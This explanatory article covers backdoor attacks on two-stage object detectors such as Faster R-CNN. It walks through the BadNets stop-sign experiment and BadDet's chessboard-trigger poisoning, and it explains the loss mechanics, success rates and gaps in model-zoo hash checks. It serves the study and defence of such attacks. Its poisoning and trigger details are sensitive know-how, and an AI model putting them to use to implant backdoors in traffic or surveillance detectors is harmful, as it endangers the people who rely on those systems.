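# Backdoor attacks on two-stage object detectors

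## What is a two-stage object detector, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

An object detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "person", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier, by contrast, gives a single label to the whole image. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Ren, He and colleagues introduced the standard example in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among its uses.

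A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and that appears only when the image contains a particular visual pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored detector on a traffic camera might find cars and read signs as well as any other detector, but report a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The behaviour is stored in the learned weights, so the program code does not have to change. How the behaviour gets into the weights depends on how the detector turns pixels into labelled boxes and, above all, on where its training labels come from.

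### One street image, step by step

The example here is a 1000-by-600-pixel photograph of a junction with a stop sign, two cars and a pedestrian. The figures below come from the original system of Ren and colleagues, which used VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, as its backbone.

First, the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (13 in this case), processes the whole image once and turns it into a feature map. The map is a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction, and each position holds a list of numbers describing what is around it. Both later stages use this map, and sharing it made the design fast. Proposing regions took only 10 of the 198 milliseconds needed to process an image on a graphics card of the time.

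The first stage, the region proposal network (RPN), slides a small network over the map and evaluates nine anchors at every position. Anchors are fixed reference boxes, here in three sizes and three shapes, and the photograph has roughly 20,000 of them. For each anchor, the RPN outputs an objectness score, which estimates how likely the anchor is to hold an object of any kind, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit better. The sign, the cars and the pedestrian should all score high, and the RPN does not distinguish between them. The score at one position depends on a patch of the photograph 228 pixels across, which is often much larger than the object. A sticker beside a small sign can therefore affect the score of the sign's box.

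By now many high-scoring boxes overlap on the sign. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it beyond a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. About 2,000 boxes are left, and the 300 with the best scores go on to the second stage as proposals. A current version, in *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* from the widely used machine learning library PyTorch, passes on up to 1,000.

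*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) had already described the second stage, the detection head. Proposals vary in size, but the head needs input of a fixed size. Region-of-interest (RoI) pooling therefore lays a grid, typically 7 by 7, over the proposal's part of the feature map and keeps the largest value in each cell. Further layers turn the result into two outputs. The first is a set of probabilities over the object classes and an extra "background" class for proposals that contain none of these objects. A softmax function produces these probabilities, so they sum to one, and raising the probability of one class lowers the combined probability of the others. The second output is a refined box, with a separate refinement for each class.

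The last step is another round of NMS, which Girshick runs separately for each class. As a result, a backdoored detector can output both the attacker's label and the correct one for the same object. Suppose a trigger causes a proposal covering a stop sign to score 0.55 for "speed limit" and 0.40 for "stop sign". Neither detection suppresses the other because they belong to different classes. PyTorch's default settings discard only scores of 0.05 or less, so the correct label also stays in the output unless the operator sets a higher threshold.

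### How training labels the boxes

Human annotators supply a box and a class for every object in the training images, and these annotations are called the ground truth. But the detector trains on thousands of anchors and proposals that no annotator drew, so the training program labels each one by its overlap with the ground-truth boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

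Suppose the annotated box of the stop sign measures 100 by 100 pixels, and a candidate box of the same size lies 20 pixels to its right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67. At a shift of 50 pixels, the candidate still covers half the sign, but the IoU is only 0.33.

The two stages use different IoU cut-offs to label training examples. In the RPN, Ren and colleagues label an anchor "object" if its IoU with any annotated box is above 0.7, or if it is the best match for an annotated box, so that every object has at least one anchor. They label any other anchor "background" if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3, and leave the rest out of training. In the detection head, Girshick gives a proposal the class of the annotated object if the IoU is at least 0.5, and treats proposals between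 0.1 and 0.5 as background. PyTorch's defaults are the same, except that proposals below 0.1 also count as background.

| Shift of the candidate box | IoU with the sign | Label in the RPN | Label in the detection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.82 | object | stop sign |
| 20 pixels | 0.67 | left out | stop sign |
| 50 pixels | 0.33 | left out | background |
| 60 pixels | 0.25 | background | background |

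Background boxes vastly outnumber the rest, so each training step draws a sample. The original RPN used 256 anchors per image, at most half of them objects. For the head, Girshick drew 64 proposals per image, a quarter of them objects. The head's loss for a proposal with label u is then

L = −log p(u) + λ · [u ≥ 1] · L(box)

where p(u) is the probability that the head gives to the label. The first term shrinks as that probability rises. The second term penalises a badly placed box. The bracket equals 1 for a real class and 0 for background, which has no true box to match, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The RPN's loss has the same form with only two labels, object and background.

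Anyone who can edit the annotations can therefore change one entry and mislabel every sampled proposal that overlaps the object enough, on every pass through the data. The type of edit determines which stage receives wrong labels. Renaming a box from "stop sign" to "speed limit" changes only the head's labels, because the RPN's labels distinguish only object from background. Deleting the box changes the labels in both stages, because the anchors and proposals around it become background. Even wrong labels that reach only the head can affect the RPN when the two stages train jointly, because errors from both stages adjust their shared backbone.

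### Measuring a detector

In testing, a detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Accepting detections with lower confidence finds more of the objects (higher recall) but usually adds more false detections (lower precision). Plotting precision against recall gives a curve for each class. The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

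The mAP score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. COCO, a benchmark of photographs with 80 object classes, averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes must fit much more tightly to score well. On the same COCO test images, the Faster R-CNN of Ren and colleagues scored 42.1% at a threshold of 0.5 and 21.5% by the COCO average. Backdoor papers use both versions of mAP, so their figures are often not comparable.

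Ren and colleagues also used mAP to measure how much the objectness scores contribute. They held the second stage fixed and gave it only 100 proposals per image from PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 classes. The mAP was 55.1% with the 100 top-ranked proposals and 44.6% with 100 drawn at random. If an object's boxes score badly in the first stage, they may never reach the second.

### Detectors without a proposal stage

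One-stage detectors predict classes and boxes directly. Versions 2 and 3 of YOLO do this relative to predefined anchors. *FCOS* (2019) also drops the anchors. A position on the feature map that falls inside an annotated box becomes a training example for that object's class, with no IoU matching, and NMS removes duplicates at the end. *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a transformer. Several layers refine a set of queries, each in effect a movable box, and training matches every annotated object to exactly one query. DINO needs no NMS, though detectors of this family can still produce duplicates. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a variant without their new training method detected the same boy three times. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that FCOS, YOLO and DINO also score each class independently, so a rising score for the wrong class does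 not by itself lower the correct class's score, whereas the softmax in Faster R-CNN does lower it.

Two-stage detectors are no longer, as a rule, more accurate than one-stage detectors, although *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual summary that they are slower but more accurate. Among the clean COCO baselines of Dunnett and colleagues, Faster R-CNN has an mAP of 37.0, FCOS 39.2 and DINO 50.4. Much depends on the training recipe, however. PyTorch's improved Faster R-CNN reaches 46.7.

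### What a backdoor is, and how it differs from an adversarial patch

In the literature on backdoors, the target class is the class the attacker wants the detector to report. The poisoning rate is the share of training images the attacker has altered, so altering 500 images in a set of 10,000 gives a rate of 5%. Some papers count objects instead. If every image in the set held ten objects and the attacker marked one in each altered image, the same attack would have a rate of 0.5%.

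Liu and colleagues write the attack as a single minimisation. Training looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

(sum over clean images of L(f(x), y)) + (sum over poisoned images of L(f(T(x)), η(y)))

Here f is the detector, L its ordinary training loss, x an image and y its annotations. T adds the trigger to the image, and η changes the annotations to what the attacker wants. Both sums use the same loss, and the training program treats the second as more training data. The two goals hardly conflict because the trigger is rare in ordinary images, so the usual check, accuracy on clean images, gives little warning. In one attack by Dunnett and colleagues, Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean COCO images fell from 37.0 to 36.2.

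Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial patches, since either may involve a sticker on a stop sign, but an adversarial patch does not require tampering with the detector. For example, in *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked a publicly available Faster R-CNN that had no backdoor. They used its trained weights to compute how to recolour the red part of a stop sign so that the detector would report a person or a sports ball. An optimiser adjusted the colours step by step, testing the sign against different backgrounds and under random distortions such as rotation and scaling. The colours had to cause a misclassification in every proposal covering the sign, because a single proposal still classified as a stop sign can spoil the attack. The printed signs fooled the detector in drive-by tests, although the more robust patterns were also more conspicuous.

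In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a pattern, called the trigger, before training, and training then fits the model to it. An adversarial patch is instead designed to fool a model that has already been trained. The trigger can be almost anything. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used a small chessboard, and Liu and colleagues used a mug. The attacker does not need the trained weights and has nothing left to compute at the time of the attack. A detector that was never trained on the trigger should have no backdoor, but retraining on trustworthy data offers no assurance against an adversarial patch, which exploits a weakness that remains after clean training.

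A simple control is therefore to show the same trigger to a clean model, as Chan and colleagues did for their disappearance attack. The trigger hid fewer than 5% of the marked objects from clean detectors, but 55% to 80% from backdoored ones, so the effect evidently did not come just from the small chessboard covering the objects. The two kinds of attack can overlap, though. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrids that need both a poisoned model and a perturbation computed at test time.

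### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker can only alter training data. Chan and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a dataset in which a small share of the images and annotations are false, and that the victim downloads it and trains in the normal way. This attacker cannot control the victim's training settings, and the evidence remains in the data, though inspection may not find it. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish dirty-label poisoning, in which the label contradicts the image, from clean-label poisoning, which changes images but leaves their labels correct. Checking only the annotations would miss clean-label poisoning.

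An attacker who controls training, such as a contractor or a cloud service, can do all of that and also rewrite the loss. Dunnett and colleagues add a term that penalises the detector when a predicted box over a marked object keeps a high score for the object's true class. They justify assuming this much control by arguing that organisations often outsource training, run it on cloud infrastructure or start from other people's weights. They also argue that altering data alone is an unreliable way to implant a strong backdoor. The customer may receive only a finished detector, with no poisoned images to find.

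The third attacker supplies pretrained weights, which the victim downloads and fine-tunes (trains further) on their own data. The attacker controls all of the first round of training but none of the second, so the backdoor has to survive training on the victim's clean data. After Chan and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Faster R-CNN on a clean dataset, the trigger still produced false objects in 93.8% of cases but changed the class of only 18.1% of marked objects. The attacker doesn't need to supply a whole detector. Abbasi and colleagues cite work in which a compromised image encoder, the counterpart of a detector's backbone, passed its backdoor on to the classifiers that others built on it.

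Whoever the attacker is, the intended effect is usually one of these:

- Misclassification: the detector reports a marked object as the target class, either the object beside the trigger ("regional") or every object in the image ("global").
- Disappearance: the detector misses a marked object.
- Generation: the detector reports an object where there is none.

The detection head in Faster R-CNN has an explicit "background" class, so Dunnett and colleagues treat disappearance as misclassification with background as the target class.

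## How was the first detector backdoor shown on traffic signs?

The first backdoor in a two-stage detector came from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a broader study of the risks of paying others to train neural networks. This practice was already common because training was expensive. For example, two days before a large machine learning conference's 2017 deadline, the price of one Amazon cloud machine with 16 graphics processors hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. Gu, Liu and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2019, with the same sign experiments.

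In the attack scenario, a customer sends a trainer the training data and a description of the network, and the trainer returns the weights. The customer tests the trained network on images the trainer has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a set level. A malicious trainer therefore needs a network that passes this test but gives the wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. The customer chose the architecture and would notice a second network added to detect the trigger and override the first, so the whole backdoor has to fit into the weights.

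Gu and colleagues showed that a network easily learns a backdoor on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label, and ran the attack for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. In the worst case, the network failed to assign the false label to 0.09% of marked digits. Traffic signs were a harder test because a camera on a car sees them at many sizes and angles, while an MNIST image holds a single digit on an empty background.

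### The sign detector and its poisoned images

Gu and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone of five convolutional layers. Its detection head classified each proposal as a stop sign, a warning sign (a yellow diamond), a speed limit sign (whatever the limit) or "not a traffic sign". They trained it on 8,612 annotated images of US roads from a dataset that Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014) had described and extended in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*. Speed limit signs had been harder to detect because they have no distinctive colour or shape. The 2014 detector of Møgelmose and colleagues found 93.6% of stop signs but only 47.7% of speed limit signs.

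Many of the images are frames of driving video, so the same physical sign can appear many times. In one test by Møgelmose and colleagues, 139 signs produced 1,279 detections, about nine each. *BadNets* does not mention keeping all frames of a sign together when splitting the images into training and test sets. If some signs appeared in both sets, the accuracy figures below are inflated for both clean and marked signs.

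The three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. To poison an image, Gu and colleagues copied it, used the annotated box to find the sign, scaled the trigger in proportion to the box and pasted it on. They then changed the sign's class in the copy's annotations and added the copy to the training set. They did not tilt the trigger to match the sign, because the annotations did not record angles.

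They changed the labels in two ways. In the single-target attack, they labeled stop signs bearing a trigger as speed limit signs. In the random-target attack, they gave any sign bearing a trigger a randomly chosen wrong class. They trained six backdoored detectors, one for each combination of the three triggers and two attacks. Both attacks change only the objects' classes, so the false labels reach the detection head but not the RPN.

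*BadNets* gives no poisoning rate for the signs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repeated the random-target attack and added a marked copy of each of their 6,889 training images, so half of the final training set was poisoned. That rate is feasible for a malicious trainer but not for someone who slips a few false images into a public dataset. *BadNets* shows that a rate of 10% was enough on the digits but does not test this for the detector.

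### Accuracy on clean and marked signs

The single-target attack gave these results, in per cent:

| | Clean detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs, correct | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
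| Marked stop signs reported as speed limit | not given | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three triggers worked on more than 90% of marked stop signs. With the yellow square, the detector labelled marked stop signs as speed-limit signs slightly more reliably than it recognised clean stop signs.

The table lacks a control showing how often a sticker confuses a clean detector. Gu and colleagues supplied one on the project's code page, where they reran the attack with a slightly different implementation and data split. A clean detector reported fewer than 1.5% of marked stop signs as speed limits, while the backdoored ones reported 90.9% to 92.1%, so the effect came from the training.

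*BadNets* puts the loss of accuracy on clean images at under 1%. This holds for the yellow square and the flower, but with the bomb, overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points and accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 12. The loss with the bomb may have been mostly chance. In the rerun, the bomb detector scored 84.1% on clean speed limit signs and the clean detector scored 83.3%. The clean detector had scored five points higher in the original experiment, so scores can differ by that much without a backdoor. A customer with no clean detector for comparison would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

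For the random-target attack, *BadNets* reports only the yellow square. The figures are the percentages of signs classified correctly, so a low number in the last column is a success for the attacker:

| | Clean signs, clean detector | Clean signs, backdoored detector | Marked signs, clean detector | Marked signs, backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 90.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 1.3 |
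| Stop | 87.8 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 0.8 |
| Speed limit | 88.3 | 83.2 | 72.6 | 0.8 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 1.9 |

(The clean detector's score on stop signs is 89.7 in the first table and 87.8 here, probably because of a mistake in the paper.) This time the clean detector was also tested on marked signs, as a control. The yellow square alone lowered its score by eight points, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the fall to 1.3%. The replication in *Fine-Pruning* got similar results, with 85% accuracy on clean signs and a 99.2% attack success rate, which measures the proportional loss of accuracy on marked signs.

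Gu and colleagues conclude that the detector assigned more than 98% of marked signs to one of the two wrong classes. The figures do not quite establish this, because signs the detector fails to detect also lower accuracy.

In the last test, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored detector identified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a real piece of paper can trigger a backdoor learned from squares pasted into training images. But the test used only one photograph, so it couldn't measure the success rate across distances, angles or weather, as later physical tests did.

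### What Gu and colleagues found inside the network

In the digit network, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the sign detector, perhaps because the trigger appeared at so many sizes and angles. They then compared the last convolutional layer's average activity on clean images with its average activity on images with the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, while the rest behaved the same on both sets. They suggest that the network detects the trigger in stages, with early layers picking up edges and patches of colour and later layers combining them.

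That layer is the feature map that both stages share. The trigger neurons therefore show that the backbone had learned to recognise the sticker, but they don't show which stage turned that signal into a false label.

Not every backdoor relies on neurons reserved for the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first removed the neurons that were inactive on clean images, trained the backdoor into the rest, and then put the removed neurons back. Clean and marked signs now activated the same small set of neurons, so an inspector who looks only for reserved neurons would miss this version. The attack still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 99% before.

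### Retraining the detector for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues next asked whether the backdoor would survive if a victim downloaded the US detector and adapted it to Swedish signs, which the Swedish dataset divides into five classes. In their scenario, the victim followed common advice of the time and kept the convolutional layers unchanged, retraining only the fully connected layers, from scratch, on clean Swedish images. This helps the attacker because the trigger neurons are in a layer the victim never changes.

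They also tried to strengthen the backdoor before handing over the detector, by multiplying the weights leading into the trigger neurons. The percentages of Swedish signs classified correctly were:

| Origin of the Swedish detector | Clean signs | Marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean US detector | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US detector | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 |
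| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

When the backdoor was not strengthened, the trigger lowered the backdoored detector's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean one's by 2.5. The backdoor survived but was much weaker than in the US detector, which had misread almost every sign with the trigger. The victim would have noticed nothing wrong, because accuracy on clean signs was slightly better than with the clean US detector.

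The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract matches only the strengthened versions. At a factor of 20, accuracy on marked signs was 25.1 points below that of the detector with a clean origin. Gu and colleagues report that accuracy on clean signs fell by 3%, but their own table shows a drop of 4.4 points against the same detector. Stronger settings reduced it further, and a victim who knew what accuracy to expect might reject the resulting detector.

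The attacker also could no longer choose which wrong label the trigger produced, because the Swedish detector had new classes and a new final layer. The trigger still caused errors. The experiment did not test what happens when the victim retrains the convolutional layers too.

### How model libraries checked their downloads

The Swedish attack works in practice only if someone downloads the backdoored network. Gu and colleagues therefore examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained networks. A wiki page listed the models and linked each to a short description, which linked to the weights on an outside server. The description was supposed to include a SHA1 hash, a short string computed from the file. Users could compute the hash of the file they downloaded and compare it with the listed one. A mismatch would mean that the file had changed.

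In the journal version's count, 20 of 27 model descriptions listed no hash, so users had nothing to compare a downloaded file against. The hash for one popular model, Network in Network, did not match its file. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but none of the 25 comments under the model mentioned the mismatch. Caffe's download script did check hashes, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users were probably downloading by hand.

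Keras, another machine learning framework, listed a hash for every model in its library of pretrained models and had a function to check the hashes, but a bug prevented the check from running. Gu and colleagues replaced a hash with zeros, and Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to the developers.

An attacker could have exploited these gaps by breaking into a server or by swapping the file during an unencrypted download. On the Caffe wiki, an attacker could more simply have edited a link to point to a backdoored model and listed a matching hash. A hash reveals tampering only if it comes from a trustworthy source, so *BadNets* recommends that authors sign their models digitally. A signature proves only who supplied the weights, so a dishonest trainer could still sign a backdoored model. The survey describes the gaps as they stood between 2017 and 2019, and Gu and colleagues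 report no case of anyone exploiting them.

### What the experiment left untested

Later researchers have tended to treat *BadNets* as work on classification, although its network was a Faster R-CNN. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that backdoors in object detection had not been studied, and Dunnett and colleagues credit Chan's group, rather than Gu and colleagues, with introducing the subject. That is a little unfair to the stop sign experiment, but the experiment did evaluate the detector much like a classifier, by checking which class it gave each sign.

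Gu and colleagues report no test of whether a sticker on a stop sign also changes the label of a warning sign beside it. The dataset was poorly suited to such a test because its original part has 7,855 annotated signs in 6,610 images, so most images contain only one. Gu and colleagues also do not report what happens when the sticker is on a wall or a parked car, where the detector might find a speed limit sign that does not exist. Their accuracy figures do not measure such false detections.

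*BadNets* reports neither mAP nor an IoU threshold, and it does not define accuracy for a detector. So readers cannot tell how closely a "speed limit" box had to fit the marked stop sign to count as a success, or whether the trigger shifted or stretched the boxes.

The most serious omission for a car or a traffic camera is that the single-target results show how often the false label appeared, but not how often the correct label appeared with it. The final NMS runs class by class, so a marked stop sign can keep its correct box beside the false one, and a car that received both labels could still stop. The 1.3% accuracy in the random-target attack suggests that the correct label rarely survived, but only if the scoring counted every box over a sign and not just the one with the highest score.

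## How does poisoned training data make a detector misclassify marked objects?

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues generalised the relabelling that Gu and colleagues had used on stop signs by poisoning ordinary photographs of people, animals, vehicles and household objects. They scored the results box by box, as is usual for detectors. Dunnett and colleagues still used this misclassification attack as their baseline in 2026.

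### Editing the pixels and the annotations

To poison an image, the attacker first adds the trigger to the pixels. Liu and colleagues give the usual formula, a weighted average of two pictures:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger and x′ is the poisoned image. The weight α sets how visible the trigger is. It is 0 outside the trigger's area, so the rest of the image is unchanged, and a value of 1 inside that area would hide the original pixels. Chan and colleagues used a chessboard trigger with α = 0.5. On a surface with a brightness of 200 (on a scale from 0 to 255), its white squares have a brightness of about 228 and its black squares 100. With α = 0.1, the values are about 206 and 180, and the chessboard is hard to see.

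The attacker then edits the annotations. Each object has a box b and a class y, and c stands for the target class:

- In the regional attack, the attacker puts a chessboard in the top-left corner of an object's box and changes that object's annotation from (b, y) to (b, c).
- In the global attack, the attacker puts one chessboard in the top-left corner of the image and changes the annotation of every object in it from (b, y) to (b, c).

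The attacker changes only the object's class label and leaves its bounding box as it was, so that the detector finds the object as usual but gives it the wrong class. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, still describes misclassification this way, as an incorrect label on an accurate box.

In the main experiments, the target class was "person" and the poisoning rate was 30%. The PASCAL VOC 2007 training set has about 5,000 images, so the attacker would have to alter about 1,500. The changes are easy to see. Someone who opened one of these images with its annotations might find a bus with a chessboard on its corner and the label "person". The attack relies on nobody looking closely, or on the victim mistaking such labels for ordinary annotation errors.

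### One poisoned image in training

For example, an attacker might start with a 500-by-375-pixel photograph that contains only a parked car. The attacker adds a chessboard pattern 29 pixels wide to a corner of the car's bounding box and changes the car's label to "person". Faster R-CNN enlarges the photograph to 800 by 600 pixels before processing it, so the chessboard becomes about 46 pixels wide and spans about three positions on the feature map in each direction.

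The RPN's labels do not depend on the object's class, so they are the same for the poisoned image as for the clean photograph. The corrections that move its anchors onto the car are also the same. The poisoned image therefore trains the RPN to propose a car with a chessboard on it. This helps the attacker, because the head can mislabel only objects that the RPN proposes.

In the detection head, every proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the car's box now has the label "person". Girshick's sampling rule draws 64 proposals from this photograph each time it is used in training, and up to 16 of them carry the false label. The loss for each of these is −log p(person), which falls only if the head gives "person" a higher probability.

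The false label also affects the box. The head calculates a separate box refinement for each class, and the loss corrects only the refinement for the labeled class. A marked car labeled "person" therefore trains the "person" refinement, which otherwise trains mostly on tall, narrow boxes. The poisoned examples train it to fit a wide car when the chessboard is present, so the false detection can also have an accurate box.

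Meanwhile, the clean images contain many similar cars with the label "car". The chessboard is the only consistent difference between the two groups. A small calculation shows how much the head gains by using it. Suppose that 30% of the cars in the training set have the chessboard and the label "person". A head that ignored the chessboard could do no better than to give every car a probability of 70% for "car" and 30% for "person". Its average loss per proposal would be

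−0.7 · ln 0.7 − 0.3 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

A head that uses the chessboard can bring this loss close to zero. If only 1% of the cars were poisoned, ignoring the chessboard would add only 0.06 to the loss, so training would do much less to make the weights respond to it. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the poisoning rate strongly affects the success of all their attacks.

### From "car" to "person": an illustration

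The head first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

For an unmarked car, let the logits be 4 for "car", 0 for "person" and 1 for "background". The probability of "car" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e¹) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 94%

Suppose that the chessboard moves the logits to 1 for "car", 5 for "person" and 1 for "background". The probability of "person" is then

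e⁵ / (e¹ + e⁵ + e¹) = 148.4 / 153.8 ≈ 96%

The loss determines the direction of this change. The slope of −log p with respect to a class's logit is the class's probability minus 1 for the class in the label, and the probability itself for any other class. When the marked car, labeled "person", first appears in training, the detector gives 94% to "car" and 2% to "person", so the slopes are about 0.94 for "car", −0.98 for "person" and 0.05 for "background". Training moves each logit against its slope, so it lowers "car" and raises "person" by nearly equal amounts and hardly changes "background". By the end of training, the loss on the marked car has fallen from 4.07 to 0.04. The gradients are then close to zero, so further training on the same image changes little.

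### Why unmarked objects keep their labels

Dunnett and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a backdoor does so little harm on clean images. They split the features of a proposal into a clean part and a trigger part, which is zero when there is no trigger. In the illustration, the trigger part lowers the logit of "car" by 3 and raises that of "person" by 5. For an unmarked car, the trigger part is zero, so the logits remain at 4, 0 and 1, and the detector still gives "car" a probability of 94%.

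The clean training images also keep the detector classifying unmarked objects normally. If the weights changed so that unmarked cars scored as people, the loss on the clean 70% of the images would rise at once. In the version of the attack that Dunnett and colleagues tested, each poisoned image contains exactly one marked object. Its other objects keep their correct labels, so the same photograph can contain a marked car labelled "person" and an unmarked car labelled "car".

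Dunnett and colleagues derive their result for a penalty that they add to the loss, and they assume that the last layer is linear and that the trigger features are uncorrelated with the clean ones. A real network meets these conditions only roughly. Its backbone has a limited number of filters, and some will respond both to chessboards and to similar patterns, such as tiled floors or checked shirts. Their analysis therefore explains why the damage is small but doesn't predict its size.

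### Success rates on VOC 2007 and COCO

Chan and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone on VOC 2007 and on COCO, which has many more small objects. The chessboard was 29 pixels wide in the regional attack and 49 in the global one. An attack on an object counted as a success if the trigger caused a "person" box with a confidence and an IoU both above 0.5. They divided the number of successes by the number of objects of other classes in the clean test set.

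The last row of the table comes from the original experiments of Ren and colleagues, who also trained a Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, but without a backdoor. This was a separate run, so it is only a rough baseline. All figures are percentages.

| | Regional, VOC 2007 | Regional, COCO | Global, VOC 2007 | Global, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 88.2 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 47.4 |
| mAP on clean images, backdoored | 67.2 | 36.1 | 66.4 | 35.3 |
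| mAP on clean images, Ren and colleagues | 69.9 | 41.5 | 69.9 | 41.5 |

The regional attack works on VOC 2007. When Chan and colleagues scored the attacked images against the false annotations, the average precision for "person" was 80.3%, compared with 74.9% for real people in clean images, so the detector was slightly better at misclassifying marked buses and dogs as people than at detecting real people.

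The detector also assigns high confidence to the false labels. In the regional attack, their average confidence was above 0.86, and more than 80% of them scored above 0.93. The corresponding figures for the global attack were 0.8 and 0.85. Raising the confidence threshold enough to remove the false detections would therefore also remove many correct ones.

The success rate is lenient in that it counts a success even if a correct "car" box remains next to the false "person" box. But it also counts an object that the detector would have missed anyway as a failure of the attack, which makes it stricter.

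It is harder to determine how much the attacks reduce accuracy on clean images. Chan and colleagues report a drop of under 10% for all their attacks. The backdoored detectors' scores are 2.7 to 3.5 points below those of Ren and colleagues on VOC 2007 and 5.4 to 6.2 points below on COCO, but differences between the two training runs may account for part of this gap.

The later tests by Dunnett and colleagues give a better comparison, because they trained the clean and the backdoored detectors with the same software. With the regional attack, the mAP of Faster R-CNN on COCO fell from 37.0 to 35.0 by the stricter COCO average. On the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs, it fell from 55.3 to 48.7 with the trigger at fixed positions and to 47.5 with random positions. The other three detectors they tested all lost less from this attack with fixed positions. A customer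 who knew what score to expect could well notice a fall of seven points, but most customers have no such reference, and 48.7 does not look suspicious by itself.

A backdoor may change a detector's raw predictions on clean images even when the mAP hardly changes. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often detectors predict each class before NMS removes the duplicates. On 800 COCO images without triggers, the mix of classes predicted by a clean Faster R-CNN closely followed the training data, while that of a backdoored one deviated in several classes. Wang and colleagues studied backdoors that disrupt a whole scene at once, for instance by filling it with false objects, so their result does not show that a regional misclassification attack causes the same deviation.

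### Changing the trigger, its position and the target class

Chan and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, using Faster R-CNN on VOC 2007. Two of these tests, with results in per cent, were:

| | Regional success | Global success | Clean mAP, regional | Clean mAP, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 88.2 | 61.5 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| Trigger at random positions | 88.3 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |
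| "Sheep" as the target class | 85.2 | 69.4 | 67.5 | 63.0 |

In the regional attack, a chessboard trigger of only 5 by 5 pixels still worked reasonably well. After the usual image enlargement, it measures 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of the 16-by-16-pixel area that corresponds to one position on the feature map. This is enough because the backbone's first layers work at full resolution and can pick up the chessboard's edges before later layers reduce the grid.

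*Visibility.* Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 made little difference, even though the trigger was then almost invisible. The network needs only a pattern that appears reliably with the false label and rarely without it. A faint pattern can be enough because, as calculated above, any usable signal lets the head avoid most of the loss. But Chan and colleagues changed size and visibility separately, so these tests do not show that a trigger both tiny and faint would work. They also added every trigger digitally, which preserves a faint pattern far better than photographing a printed trigger would.

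Pictures of a watermelon, a sun and a Pokéball (a toy ball from the Pokémon games) gave almost the same results as the chessboard, so an attacker can choose a trigger that does not look out of place. These were small pictures pasted into photographs, so the test gives little evidence of how well a real watermelon would work, since its appearance changes with the light and the viewing angle.

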